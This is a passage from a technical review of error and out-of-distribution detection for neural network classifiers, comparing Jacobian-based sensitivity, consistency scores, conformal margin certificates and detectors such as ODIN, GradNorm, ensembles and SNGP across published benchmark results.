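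The test has two gaps. It skipped any group with fewer than five errors, which for an accurate model removes the groups with the largest margins, where the confident errors are. It also measured the length of the displacement but not its direction, which can matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved the images about half as far as brightening did but flipped 22% of the labels, compared with 3% for brightening.

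### Where confidence is misleading

The redundancy condition can fail when something has distorted the model's output. Kalita and Singh found two such cases.

Image noise is one case where the consistency score can do better than a confidence score. Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 were tested on a standard set of corrupted images, with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The consistency score was slightly worse than MSP over the whole set, at 0.828 against 0.835, but it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four kinds of noise. The models were badly overconfident on these images, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, stability scores added more to confidence scores where the models were more overconfident.

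Blurring was the most useful single edit for noisy images. A score based on it alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise was probably responsible for the original answer. This result doesn't automatically carry over to the Jacobian norm, because the norm summarizes the model's response to tiny steps in every direction, while blurring takes one fairly large step that is likely to lead back towards the clean image.

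The gain is hard to use in practice because an operator would need to know in advance roughly what was wrong with the images. When Kalita and Singh fitted the combined score on labelled examples of the same corruption, stability added 0.13 to the AUROC on noisy images. The gain was 0.067 when the examples included other kinds of noise, 0.009 when they were clean images, and 0.002 when they covered every family of corruption except noise.

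The other case is images that an attacker has changed slightly to produce a wrong answer. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2, 4 or 8 gray levels out of 255. The table gives AUROCs for telling the altered images from clean ones.

| Score | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, all six edits | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, noise edit only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
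| Change in the last hidden layer under the six edits | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

MSP is worse than guessing here because the attack makes the model more confident in the wrong class than it usually is in the right one. The consistency score does much better, as Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment. Measuring how far the edits move the last hidden layer works better still.

The third row is the most relevant to the Jacobian, because adding a little random noise and measuring the change in output is a finite-difference estimate of the Frobenius norm. Stability under noise alone was a poor detector. Against the two larger attacks it was worse than guessing, so the altered images were more stable under noise than the clean ones.

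That seems to conflict with *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018), which used a Jacobian norm directly. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images flagged 6% of them, along with 96% to 100% of the images altered by three standard attacks. The results probably differ because the attacks stopped at different points. Finlay and colleagues altered each image only until the label changed, which leaves it close to the decision boundary, where the Jacobian tends to be large. The attack in Kalita and Singh's test kept raising the model's loss for a fixed number of steps, which can carry an image well past the boundary into a flatter region. Storm and colleagues similarly saw sensitivity fall again as they pushed a 9 further towards a 4.

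Alarms of both kinds weaken against inputs that an attacker designs with the alarm in mind.

### A guarantee from the margin alone

The flip inequality also leads to a certificate. To apply the inequality directly, one would have to run the model on all the edited copies of an image, and by then one would already know whether the label had flipped. Kalita and Singh avoid this by measuring displacements on other images beforehand:

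1. Collect $n$ images from the source the model will face in use. They don't need labels.
2. Apply the six edits to each image and record $R$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the longest of its six displacements.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate $\beta$. Sort the $n$ values of $R$ and let $q$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up. With 1,000 images and $\beta = 0.05$, that is the 951st smallest.
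4. Certify a new image if its margin is greater than $q$.

If one of the edits would flip the label of a certified image, then by the inequality that image's $R$ must be at least as large as its margin, and therefore larger than $q$. A new image's $R$ exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\beta$, as long as the new image and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's $R$ is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n + 1$ values. Exchangeability holds for independent draws from one source but may fail if the new image comes from a different camera or hospital. The approach is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past examples to give a guarantee without assuming a particular probability distribution.

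A new image takes only one model run. The guarantee held in all 84 evaluations:

| Tolerated rate $\beta$ | Images certified | Certified and flipped, worst evaluation | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The guarantee limits the share of all images that are both certified and unstable, which is weaker than limiting the share of certified images that are unstable. With 23.2% of images certified, a 5% limit would still allow more than a fifth of the certified ones to flip. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, only 1.2% of images received a certificate at $\beta = 0.05$, so the limit could not have been broken. The result is more informative for transformers on STL-10, one of the other photograph sets, where the certificate covered 63.5% of images.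 The proof doesn't strictly apply to the retinal scans, because the images used to set the threshold had a different mix of diseases from the test images, although no violations occurred.

The certificate is a threshold on the margin, so it adds nothing to the margin as a warning score. However, it provides a way to choose that threshold without labels. It also became very conservative on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, certifying at most 0.8% of them, and none of the certified predictions flipped.

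### Why did the robust radius do better?

Yan and Weng's robust radius outperformed MSP by 0.028 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but Kalita and Singh's consistency score underperformed MSP by 0.016 on networks trained on the same data. Both scores reflect how easily a prediction flips, so the difference in their results needs explaining.

Part of the difference between the radius and label stability comes from how the scores are defined. The radius is roughly the margin divided by a slope, so it keeps the information in the margin and adjusts it. It also takes a different value for almost every image, while label stability has only seven possible values and most images share the highest. For example, frozen convolutional networks on STL-10 kept their labels after about 97.5% of the edits. With six edits per image, that is an average of 0.15 flips, so at least 85% of the images had no flips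 and label stability couldn't rank them.

The baselines differ too. Yan and Weng didn't test the plain logit margin, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the slope and how much from using logits.

Sensitivity could add information when rounding leaves confidence scores tied. When a model is extremely confident, the computer rounds its top probability to exactly 1, so maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't rank these predictions against each other. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) report this problem in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. For a transformer with 98.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rounding affected 82% of predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. For the same model and predictions, MSP's AUROC was 0.693 at 16-bit precision, 0.859 at 32-bit and 0.949 at 64-bit.

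Yan and Weng's network was also very accurate, and its MSP score is a little low compared with other studies. ODIN, which rescales the logits and so can avoid the rounding, did somewhat better on the same network. Rounding may therefore explain some of the radius's advantage, and repeating the MSP test in 64-bit precision would show whether it does. Jaeger and colleagues recommend either using 64-bit precision or rescaling the logits for any ranking based on MSP. Ranking by the logit margin instead also avoids the problem.

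Training accounts for more of the difference. The radius's highest AUROCs came from a network trained with Yan and Weng's method, which improved MSP too. Jaeger and colleagues warn that a method that changes the classifier also changes which predictions are wrong, so its AUROC can rise because the new errors are easier to detect. The warning applies only mildly here, because Yan and Weng also report accuracy and the area under the risk-coverage curve, and their method kept accuracy about the same on this network.

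Finally, the radius's advantage depended on the dataset, disappearing on CIFAR-100 and reversing on ImageNet. The advantage seems to be greatest on a dataset of small images with ten classes and very few errors, so generalizing from such a dataset would be unwise.

### When the baseline is broken

Several studies have measured how well MSP detects errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so we know roughly what to expect. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) is a useful independent check because it doesn't promote a new score.

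| Study | Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Weng | WideResNet-28 | 97.6% | 0.898 |
| Yan and Weng | ResNet-110 | 96.4% | 0.924 |
| Kalita and Singh | 14 networks | – | 0.920 |
| Gogulapati | ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 0.923 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Small convolutional network | 94.4% | 0.937 |

Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, reports an MSP AUROC of 0.505, barely better than guessing, for a ResNet-50 with 94% accuracy. The paper proposes a detector trained on frequency patterns and other statistics of the network's hidden layers. Its average AUROC was 0.790, much higher than 0.505 but well below the normal MSP score of about 0.92.

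The scores behind the average also varied widely across the three seeds, at 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 (standard deviation 0.253). One detector failed completely, and only one of the three would have beaten a working MSP baseline.

All seven of the paper's baselines scored between 0.327 and 0.557, so a fault in the evaluation seems more likely than a weakness in every method. Arunan suggests instead that the baselines did badly because ordinary errors are harder to detect than unfamiliar inputs, but the studies in the table tested ordinary errors too.

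As evidence for its central idea, the paper reports that the frequency content of the hidden layers changed more from layer to layer for wrong predictions than for right ones ($p < 0.001$). The average difference was only 1.9%, or 0.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 if both groups are roughly normally distributed. A difference this small is statistically significant across 10,000 images, but it barely helps to predict whether the model is wrong about any single image.

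### What the large benchmarks found

Jaeger and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of warning scores. They tested each score on six image datasets, including wildlife camera photographs and microscope images of tissue, using both ordinary test images and several kinds of shift. None of the published methods beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Three methods designed to improve on that baseline did not reliably do so even on the datasets they were first tested on.

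Adding another score to MSP can hurt performance. When Gogulapati combined MSP and a related confidence score with the distance between an image's features and the typical features of its predicted class, the AUROC fell from about 0.923 to 0.881. The distance alone had an AUROC of only 0.822, and the combining model had just 76 errors to learn from. This was one network with one seed, but it shows why a sensitivity score needs testing in combination with other scores as well as alone.

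*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compares a new score with 19 existing ones, including MSP, on five ImageNet classifiers and many sets of corrupted or unusual images. For the three classifiers covered in most detail, no existing score beat MSP unless it was built on MSP.

They also found a redundancy similar to the one Kalita and Singh describe. Comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class, rather than those of the whole training set, improved a feature-based score by 5.6 AUROC points. The improvement shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with MSP, because MSP already contained most of the information.

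Their own method, CANARY, is meant to capture information that MSP leaves out. It discards the main directions in which the features vary, since these mostly separate the classes, and measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. Combining this measure with MSP raised the average AUROC from 0.854 to 0.855 on the classifier where MSP was strongest on clean images, and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the one where it was weakest. These gains are small but consistent, as CANARY matched or beat MSP in 379 of 385 tests and its worst loss was 0.0002. The gains were larger where MSP was weaker, which fits Kalita and Singh's finding that stability helps most when confidence is misleading.

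Neither benchmark includes a Jacobian norm or a robust radius measured in pixels. The closest method in Shin and Kim's tests is fDBD, which uses the distance to the decision boundary in the network's internal feature space. It beat MSP by 0.009 and 0.013 on the two networks they tested with corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but lost by 0.02 to 0.04 on the three ImageNet classifiers. Yan and Weng's radius also did better on small images and worse on ImageNet, so image size or the number of classes may affect how well boundary distances work in general.

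Shin and Kim point out that CANARY can't catch a confident error if the image's features look typical of the wrong class. They propose adding the distance to the boundary as a signal for those cases. It is unclear whether this would help, since an image that looks typical of the wrong class may also lie far from any boundary.

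## How does it compare with uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs?

A prediction can be unreliable because the input is noisy, or because the training data didn't determine what the model should do with that input. The Jacobian measures how much noise in the input changes the prediction. Most uncertainty estimates and detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to detect gaps in the training data instead, so they can disagree with a Jacobian score even when both are working correctly.

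### Noisy inputs and uncertain weights

Suppose an input contains a random error with covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$. Linearization multiplies the error by the Jacobian, so the covariance of the output is approximately

$$J\,\Sigma_x\,J^\top$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual outputs. If the output is an image such as an MRI scan, they give an error bar for each pixel. If every input value has independent noise of variance $\varepsilon$, the variances sum to $\varepsilon\|J\|_F^2$, the average-case formula that Novak and colleagues used.

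The same reasoning works for the weights. Let $J_\theta$ be the matrix of weight gradients, with one row per output and one column per weight. If the training data leave the weights uncertain, with covariance $\Sigma_\theta$, the output covariance is approximately

$$J_\theta\,\Sigma_\theta\,J_\theta^\top$$

The linearized Laplace method uses this formula with $\Sigma_\theta$ set to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply as a weight changes, only a narrow range of values for that weight fits the data well, so its variance is small. For ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, the full matrix would have about 650 trillion entries, so practical versions approximate it or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

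A one-input model shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose we fit the slope $w$ of $f(x) = wx$ to 100 training points, all at $x = 1$ or $x = -1$, whose labels have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted slope is 2, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$. When the model is used, each input has a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Input | Jacobian | Output spread from input noise | Output spread from the uncertain slope |
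|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

At 0.1, input noise matters 40 times as much as uncertainty in the slope. At 20, far outside the training range, uncertainty in the slope matters five times as much as input noise. An alarm based on the Jacobian would give the same reading for all three inputs. Neither formula includes label noise or the possibility that the true relationship stops being linear somewhere between 1 and 20.

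### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble estimates the effect of uncertain weights by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and measuring the spread of their predictions. The networks tend to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), averaging such networks is an effective way to detect out-of-distribution inputs and to lower the model's confidence in them. An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to run.

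Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. The Monte Carlo version keeps switching units off after training, runs the same input perhaps 20 times, and measures how much the outputs vary. This variation depends partly on the share of units switched off, which a person usually chooses.

Both methods change the weights by finite amounts, much as adding noise to an image changes the input by a finite amount, so neither relies on linearization. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading.

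Uncertainty from the weights and sensitivity to the input can rise together, as they did in Storm and colleagues' digit classifier. But their uncertainty estimate also included each network's ordinary uncertainty near a decision boundary, so it didn't measure uncertainty from the weights alone.

### Weights that the data leave undetermined

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The training data then determine only the sum of the weights. If the sum should be 2, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit the data perfectly, and all predict 2 for the input (1, 1). For the input (1, −1), they predict 0, 2 and −2. If training produces the weights (1, 1), the Jacobian is (1, 1) at both inputs, so it doesn't show that the data determine the prediction at the first input but not at the second.

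Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles*, designed a score for this kind of gap:

1. Find the $m$ weight directions along which the training loss curves most. The algorithm for this, the Lanczos iteration, is a relative of power iteration that finds several directions at once.
2. For a new input, compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights.
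3. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along those $m$ directions.
4. Report the length of what is left.

In the two-weight example, the loss is flat along the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the weight gradient is the input $(x_1, x_2)$. The score is therefore $|x_1 - x_2|/\sqrt{2}$, which is 0 for (1, 1) and 1.41 for (1, −1).

The Laplace formula uses the same gradient but divides each squared component by the curvature in its direction, so it becomes very large where the curvature is close to zero. Madras and colleagues base their score on those flat directions. They prove that the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the linearized prediction when the weights move randomly along these directions. On four small tabular datasets, the score's correlation with the spread of predictions from 20 separately trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87.

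In another test, they added features that were combinations of existing ones during training, then changed some of the test examples so that this relationship no longer held. Their score detected the altered examples better than three baselines based on distance to the nearest familiar example.

A test on photographs of celebrities was much harder. Each classifier learned one attribute from images in which that attribute always coincided with another. For example, every man wore glasses and no woman did. The researchers then mixed in photographs that broke the pattern and measured how well each score identified them. One version of their score uses the gradient of the prediction, while the other computes the gradient of the loss for each possible label and takes the smallest result.

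| Attribute learned, and its companion | Error rate when the pattern breaks | AUROC of MSP | AUROC, loss version | AUROC, prediction version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 98% | 0.738 | 0.770 | 0.364 |
| Male, hat | 96% | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.544 |
| Attractive, glasses | 90% | 0.461 | 0.454 | 0.519 |
| Attractive, hat | 93% | 0.433 | 0.456 | 0.582 |

Neither version reliably found the pattern-breaking photographs, even though the classifiers got nearly all of them wrong. Which version worked better varied by task, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which to use. The method needed 3,000 stored directions in these tests, each with as many numbers as the model has weights, so memory becomes a serious problem for large models.

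### Do weight gradients tell us anything new?

Other scores skip the Hessian and use the size of the weight gradients directly. GraN, which Lust and Condurache (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, works as follows:

1. Classify the image and note the predicted class.
2. Blur the image slightly and run the model on the blurred copy.
3. Compute the loss on the blurred copy, with the original prediction as the label, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
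4. Add up the absolute values of the gradient within each layer.
5. Feed these sums, one per layer, to a small logistic regression that predicts whether the original answer was wrong.

GraN's AUROC for detecting ordinary mistakes was 0.893 on CIFAR-10, 0.919 on photographs of house numbers and 0.933 on handwritten digits. LID, a slower detector that compares an image's internal features with those of stored training images, scored 0.873, 0.835 and 0.974. Lust and Condurache didn't compare GraN with MSP, the most important comparison. GraN's regression also has to be trained on examples of the model's mistakes.

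*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduces GradNorm, a detector of unfamiliar inputs. GradNorm measures how strongly the weights would have to change for the model to give every class equal probability. A large gradient suggests a familiar input, whereas in GraN it suggests an error.

The algebra of the last layer explains the reversal. Let $h$ be the features entering that layer, $\|h\|_1$ the sum of their absolute values, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $C$ the number of classes. Leaving out the blur, the sums of the absolute last-layer gradients are

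$$\text{GraN: } 2\,(1 - p_{\hat y})\,\|h\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{GradNorm: } \|h\|_1 \sum_{k=1}^{C}\left|p_k - \tfrac{1}{C}\right|$$

A confident prediction makes the first expression small and the second large. Each is a measure of confidence multiplied by the size of the features, so one forward pass is enough to compute both.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on two ImageNet classifiers and four sets of unfamiliar images, including plants, scenes and textures. The table gives average AUROCs. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from those typical of each class.

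| Score | ResNetv2-101 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| ODIN | 0.826 | 0.870 |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.873 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.620 | 0.468 |
| GradNorm | 0.863 | 0.881 |

GradNorm did best, but its success depended on using only the last layer's gradients. With gradients from all layers, its AUROC on the first network fell from 0.863 to 0.811. That is odd if the gradients reflect how the network processes an unfamiliar image, since most of that processing happens in earlier layers.

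Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that the gradients themselves add nothing. On six pairings of small image datasets, GradNorm averaged 0.906, while its confidence factor alone, which needs no gradient, averaged 0.935. The feature size did help on ImageNet, but multiplying it by the energy score, which also needs no gradient, gave 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm in their run.

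They also designed a score that measures how hard it would be to fit the new input while still fitting one training example from each class. Its AUROC was 0.925 with only the last layer and 0.787 with all layers. Using every layer should have helped if deep-layer gradients revealed missing features.

This criticism doesn't apply to local ensembles, because they use the curvature of the training loss, which provides information that isn't in the model's output or features for a single input.

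### Why unfamiliar inputs can have a small Jacobian

An unfamiliar input that falls between the classes may well have a large Jacobian, as points between training images did in Novak and colleagues' experiment. But it can also fall deep inside a region that the model assigns to one class.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is unavoidable for ReLU networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large. Multiply almost any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The input eventually enters a linear region that it never leaves, and from there on the logits are

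$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

with a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The gaps between the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so the probability of one class approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which would almost always hold in a normally trained network.

In a two-class model whose log-odds are $0.5t$ at distance $t$ from its boundary, the confidence at $t = 2$ is 0.73 and the slope of the probability is 0.098. At $t = 20$, they are 0.99995 and 0.00002. The logit Jacobian is 0.5 at both points, so it doesn't distinguish them either. The robust radius is even worse because it equals $t$, which makes an input look safer the farther it lies from the training data.

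Pixel values have limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues still found that their networks could be highly confident about images of noise, and they reduced the problem by training the networks to assign equal probability to every class on such images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score exceeds the others far from the training data.

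A small Jacobian can also mean that the model doesn't respond to something important. If a classifier sorts images of 3,072 values into ten classes, its Jacobian has at most ten non-zero singular values. So, to first order, changes to the image along at least 3,062 independent directions have no effect on the logits. Most of these changes should have no effect, since they don't alter what the picture shows, but some may turn one pictured object into another.

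Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that this happens in practice. For almost any handwritten digit or ImageNet picture, they could change the content that defines its class without changing the network's hidden activations. No score computed from those activations could detect such a change. They trace the problem partly to the cross-entropy loss, which does not push a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes.

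Reducing a model's sensitivity can make this worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained to resist small attacks were more vulnerable than ordinary networks to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. A low average Jacobian norm is therefore not a sufficient training goal.

### Keeping unfamiliar inputs distinguishable

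Distance-aware models address both problems by limiting sensitivity from below as well as from above. Ideally, the features $h$ would satisfy

$$L_1\|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\leq\; L_2\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. The upper limit keeps small disturbances from moving the features far. The lower limit keeps an unfamiliar input from ending up with the same features as a familiar one. In terms of the Jacobian of the features, every singular value should lie between $L_1$ and $L_2$.

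Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) gives each class a reference point in feature space. The score for a class falls towards zero as the input's features move away from that point, so an input far from every point gets a low score for all classes. The training loss includes a penalty that pushes the input gradient of the summed scores towards a length of 1, which discourages both very steep and very flat responses. Radial basis function networks, an older type of model, also base their outputs on distances to stored points. Hein and colleagues proved that the probabilities from these networks become almost uniform far from the training data.

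SNGP, or spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Limiting the spectral norms of the layers keeps the Lipschitz constant of $g$ below a number $c$. If $c < 1$, a block multiplies the distance between two points by a factor between $1 - c$ and $1 + c$. With $c = 0.5$, for example, two points 1 apart end up between 0.5 and 1.5 apart. SNGP also replaces the usual last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from its training data.

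The lower limit weakens quickly with depth, because ten such blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original value. It also can't hold for every pair of inputs if a network condenses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, since some differences have to disappear. The distance between two images' pixel values is also a poor guide to meaning, because moving a scan sideways by one pixel may change more values than adding a small tumour.

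DUQ and SNGP need only one run per input, so running them takes much less compute than running an ensemble. But both require special training, so an operator can't add them to a model that is already in use. They control the Jacobian during training, and base their warning on the input's distance to the training data.

### Input gradients that do help: ODIN and gradient angles

ODIN uses an input gradient to sharpen the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images:

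1. Divide all the logits by a large number $T$, such as 1,000, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the top probability with respect to the input.
3. Move every pixel value a tiny distance $\varepsilon$, such as 0.0014, in the direction that raises this probability.
4. Run the model again, and use the new top probability as the score.

Dividing by $T$ keeps the softmax from saturating. By linearization, the logarithm of the final score is approximately

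$$\log p_{\hat y}(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x)\|_1$$

where $p_{\hat y}$ is the softened probability. A larger gradient therefore makes an image look more familiar, which is the opposite of how a Jacobian alarm would treat it. ODIN assumes that a network responds more strongly to a push towards the predicted class when the image really contains features of that class.

ODIN's gradient step requires a backward pass and a second forward pass. ODIN beat MSP in Huang and colleagues' tests, but the energy score did about as well as ODIN without any gradient. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) reports a larger benefit on small images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, MSP also accepted 49% of unfamiliar images, while ODIN accepted 25%.

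Their own method brought this down to 8%. It ranks late-layer features by their influence on the top logit, sets the top 5% to zero and estimates the new logits by linearization. The idea is that a misleadingly confident prediction often rests on a few features, so removing them lowers confidence more on unfamiliar images. Gu and colleagues also observed larger and more scattered gradients for unfamiliar images, whereas ODIN relies on gradients being smaller for such images. Their gradients were taken with respect to features rather than pixels, so the observations don't strictly conflict, but gradient length clearly has no consistent relationship to unfamiliarity.

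The directions of gradients may be more informative than their lengths. In *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (2021), Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image for every possible label. They keep only the sign of each entry, then calculate the cosine of the angle between each pair of the resulting vectors.

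For a confident prediction $\hat y$, the gradient for any other label $i$ is approximately $\nabla z_{\hat y} - \nabla z_i$. These gradients share the term $\nabla z_{\hat y}$, so they point in similar directions if that term dominates. Schwinn and colleagues found that the gradients are usually aligned for correctly classified images and less aligned for unfamiliar or attacked images. They feed ten summary statistics of the cosines between the gradients to a simple outlier detector, fitted only to training images that the model classified correctly.

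The table shows the share of bad images each method flagged while accepting 95% of clean ones. The unfamiliar images were house numbers and random noise.

| Test | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gradient angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images | 77% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images | 7% | 23% | 86% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, attack that keeps raising the loss | 0% | 0% | 86% | 93% |
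| CIFAR-10, attack that stops at the boundary | 98% | 14% | 91% | 93% |

The last two rows support the earlier explanation of why attack detectors disagree. MSP caught almost every attack that stopped at the boundary and none that went well past it. The angles worked in both cases. Mahalanobis nearly matched them, but its detector needed examples of attacks to train on.

Schwinn and colleagues also attacked their own detector by trying to change the prediction while aligning the gradients. The attack changed the prediction for at most 1,354 of 10,000 images per dataset, and the detector flagged about 70% of these successful attacks. On CIFAR-100, using only the five most likely classes instead of all 100 lowered the overall AUROC from 0.980 to 0.977, so the method doesn't need a backward pass for every class. These results are for unfamiliar, attacked, noisy and rotated images, so they don't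 measure how well the angles would detect ordinary mistakes.

### What recent benchmarks found

Finding unfamiliar inputs and finding errors are different tasks. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. The table gives AUROCs for three of the detectors. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space, and GRAM checks whether the features in each layer vary together in the usual way.

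| Detector | Wrong against right predictions on familiar images | Unfamiliar against correctly classified images | Unfamiliar against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| KNN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM found errors no better than chance, but it separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the model had classified the familiar ones correctly. MSP found errors best but often failed to separate them from unfamiliar images. An operator who wants to catch both problems and tell them apart therefore needs more than one score. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that combining several scores also improves the detection of unfamiliar inputs alone, because different scores catch different kinds of unfamiliar input.

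The results also depended heavily on how a model was trained. The pairing of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either explained by itself. GradNorm was among the weaker detectors overall but performed at or near its best on the standard ResNet-50, so its good results in 2021 may not carry over to models trained in newer ways. Among models more accurate than the standard network, detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy rose.

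Unfamiliar images that resemble a known class are still very hard to detect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, originally labeled as an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors, not including GradNorm or ODIN, on eight classifiers. With the most accurate classifier and its best detector, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 65% of these pictures. The figure was 17% on NINCO, an earlier collection of unfamiliar images.

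Models that compare images with text did better when given a long list of class names outside ImageNet, but the best still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar objects. When the list included the correct names of those objects, the best model accepted only 6%. So its features could distinguish most of the unfamiliar objects from the known classes, and the difficulty was knowing which names to compare them with.

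Neither benchmark includes the norm of the input Jacobian. The probability Jacobian is closely tied to confidence, so its norm would probably behave more like MSP than GRAM, but nobody has shown this on the same models.

### The methods side by side

The run counts below treat a forward or backward pass as one run and leave out any one-off preparation.

| Method | What it measures | Access and runs per input | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
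|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm, robust radius | Response to small input changes | Gradients or repeated queries; from 3 to about 20 runs for most estimates | Inputs near a decision boundary | Confident errors, far-away inputs, changes the model ignores |
| ODIN | Softened confidence after a small step | Input gradients; 3 runs | Clearly unfamiliar images | Attacks that raise confidence |
| Angles between class gradients | Whether the gradients for different labels line up | Input gradients; about 6 runs with five classes | Unfamiliar and attacked images | Some attacks designed against it |
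| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks | Several trained networks; 1 run each | Inputs on which the training data leave the answer open | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread when random units are off | A network with dropout; about 20 runs | Some of what an ensemble catches | Mistakes that survive the loss of random units |
| Linearized Laplace, local ensembles | Dependence on poorly determined weights | Weights and training data; 1 forward pass and 1 backward pass per output | Broken links between features | Very different networks that fit the data equally well |
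| GraN | Weight gradients on a blurred copy | Weights and labelled mistakes; 3 runs | Mistakes, especially on noisy images | Confident mistakes that blurring doesn't disturb |
| GradNorm | Confidence times feature size | Last-layer features; 1 run | Clearly unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images with strong features and a confident prediction |
| DUQ, SNGP | Distance from the training data | Special training; 1 run | Inputs far from the training data | Differences that the features lose |
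| KNN, Mahalanobis | Distance from familiar features | Stored training features or their statistics; 1 run | Unfamiliar images | Many ordinary mistakes, objects close to a known class |

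## Does it work when the output is an image or a forecast?

Many models output quantities, such as the pixel values of a scan or the height of a wave, instead of class labels. These regression models usually have no softmax at the end, so high confidence alone doesn't shrink their Jacobian. Many also report no confidence score, so a sensitivity score could be more useful for them than for a classifier, which already provides one.

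Sensitivity also has a more direct link to error. Let $y$ be the correct output, and suppose that measurement noise $e$ moves the input from $x$ to $x+e$. By linearization, the model's error is

$$f(x+e) - y \;\approx\; \big(f(x) - y\big) + J e$$

If the noise is independent, with variance $\varepsilon$ in each input value, the expected squared error is about

$$\|f(x)-y\|_2^2 + \varepsilon\,\|J\|_F^2$$

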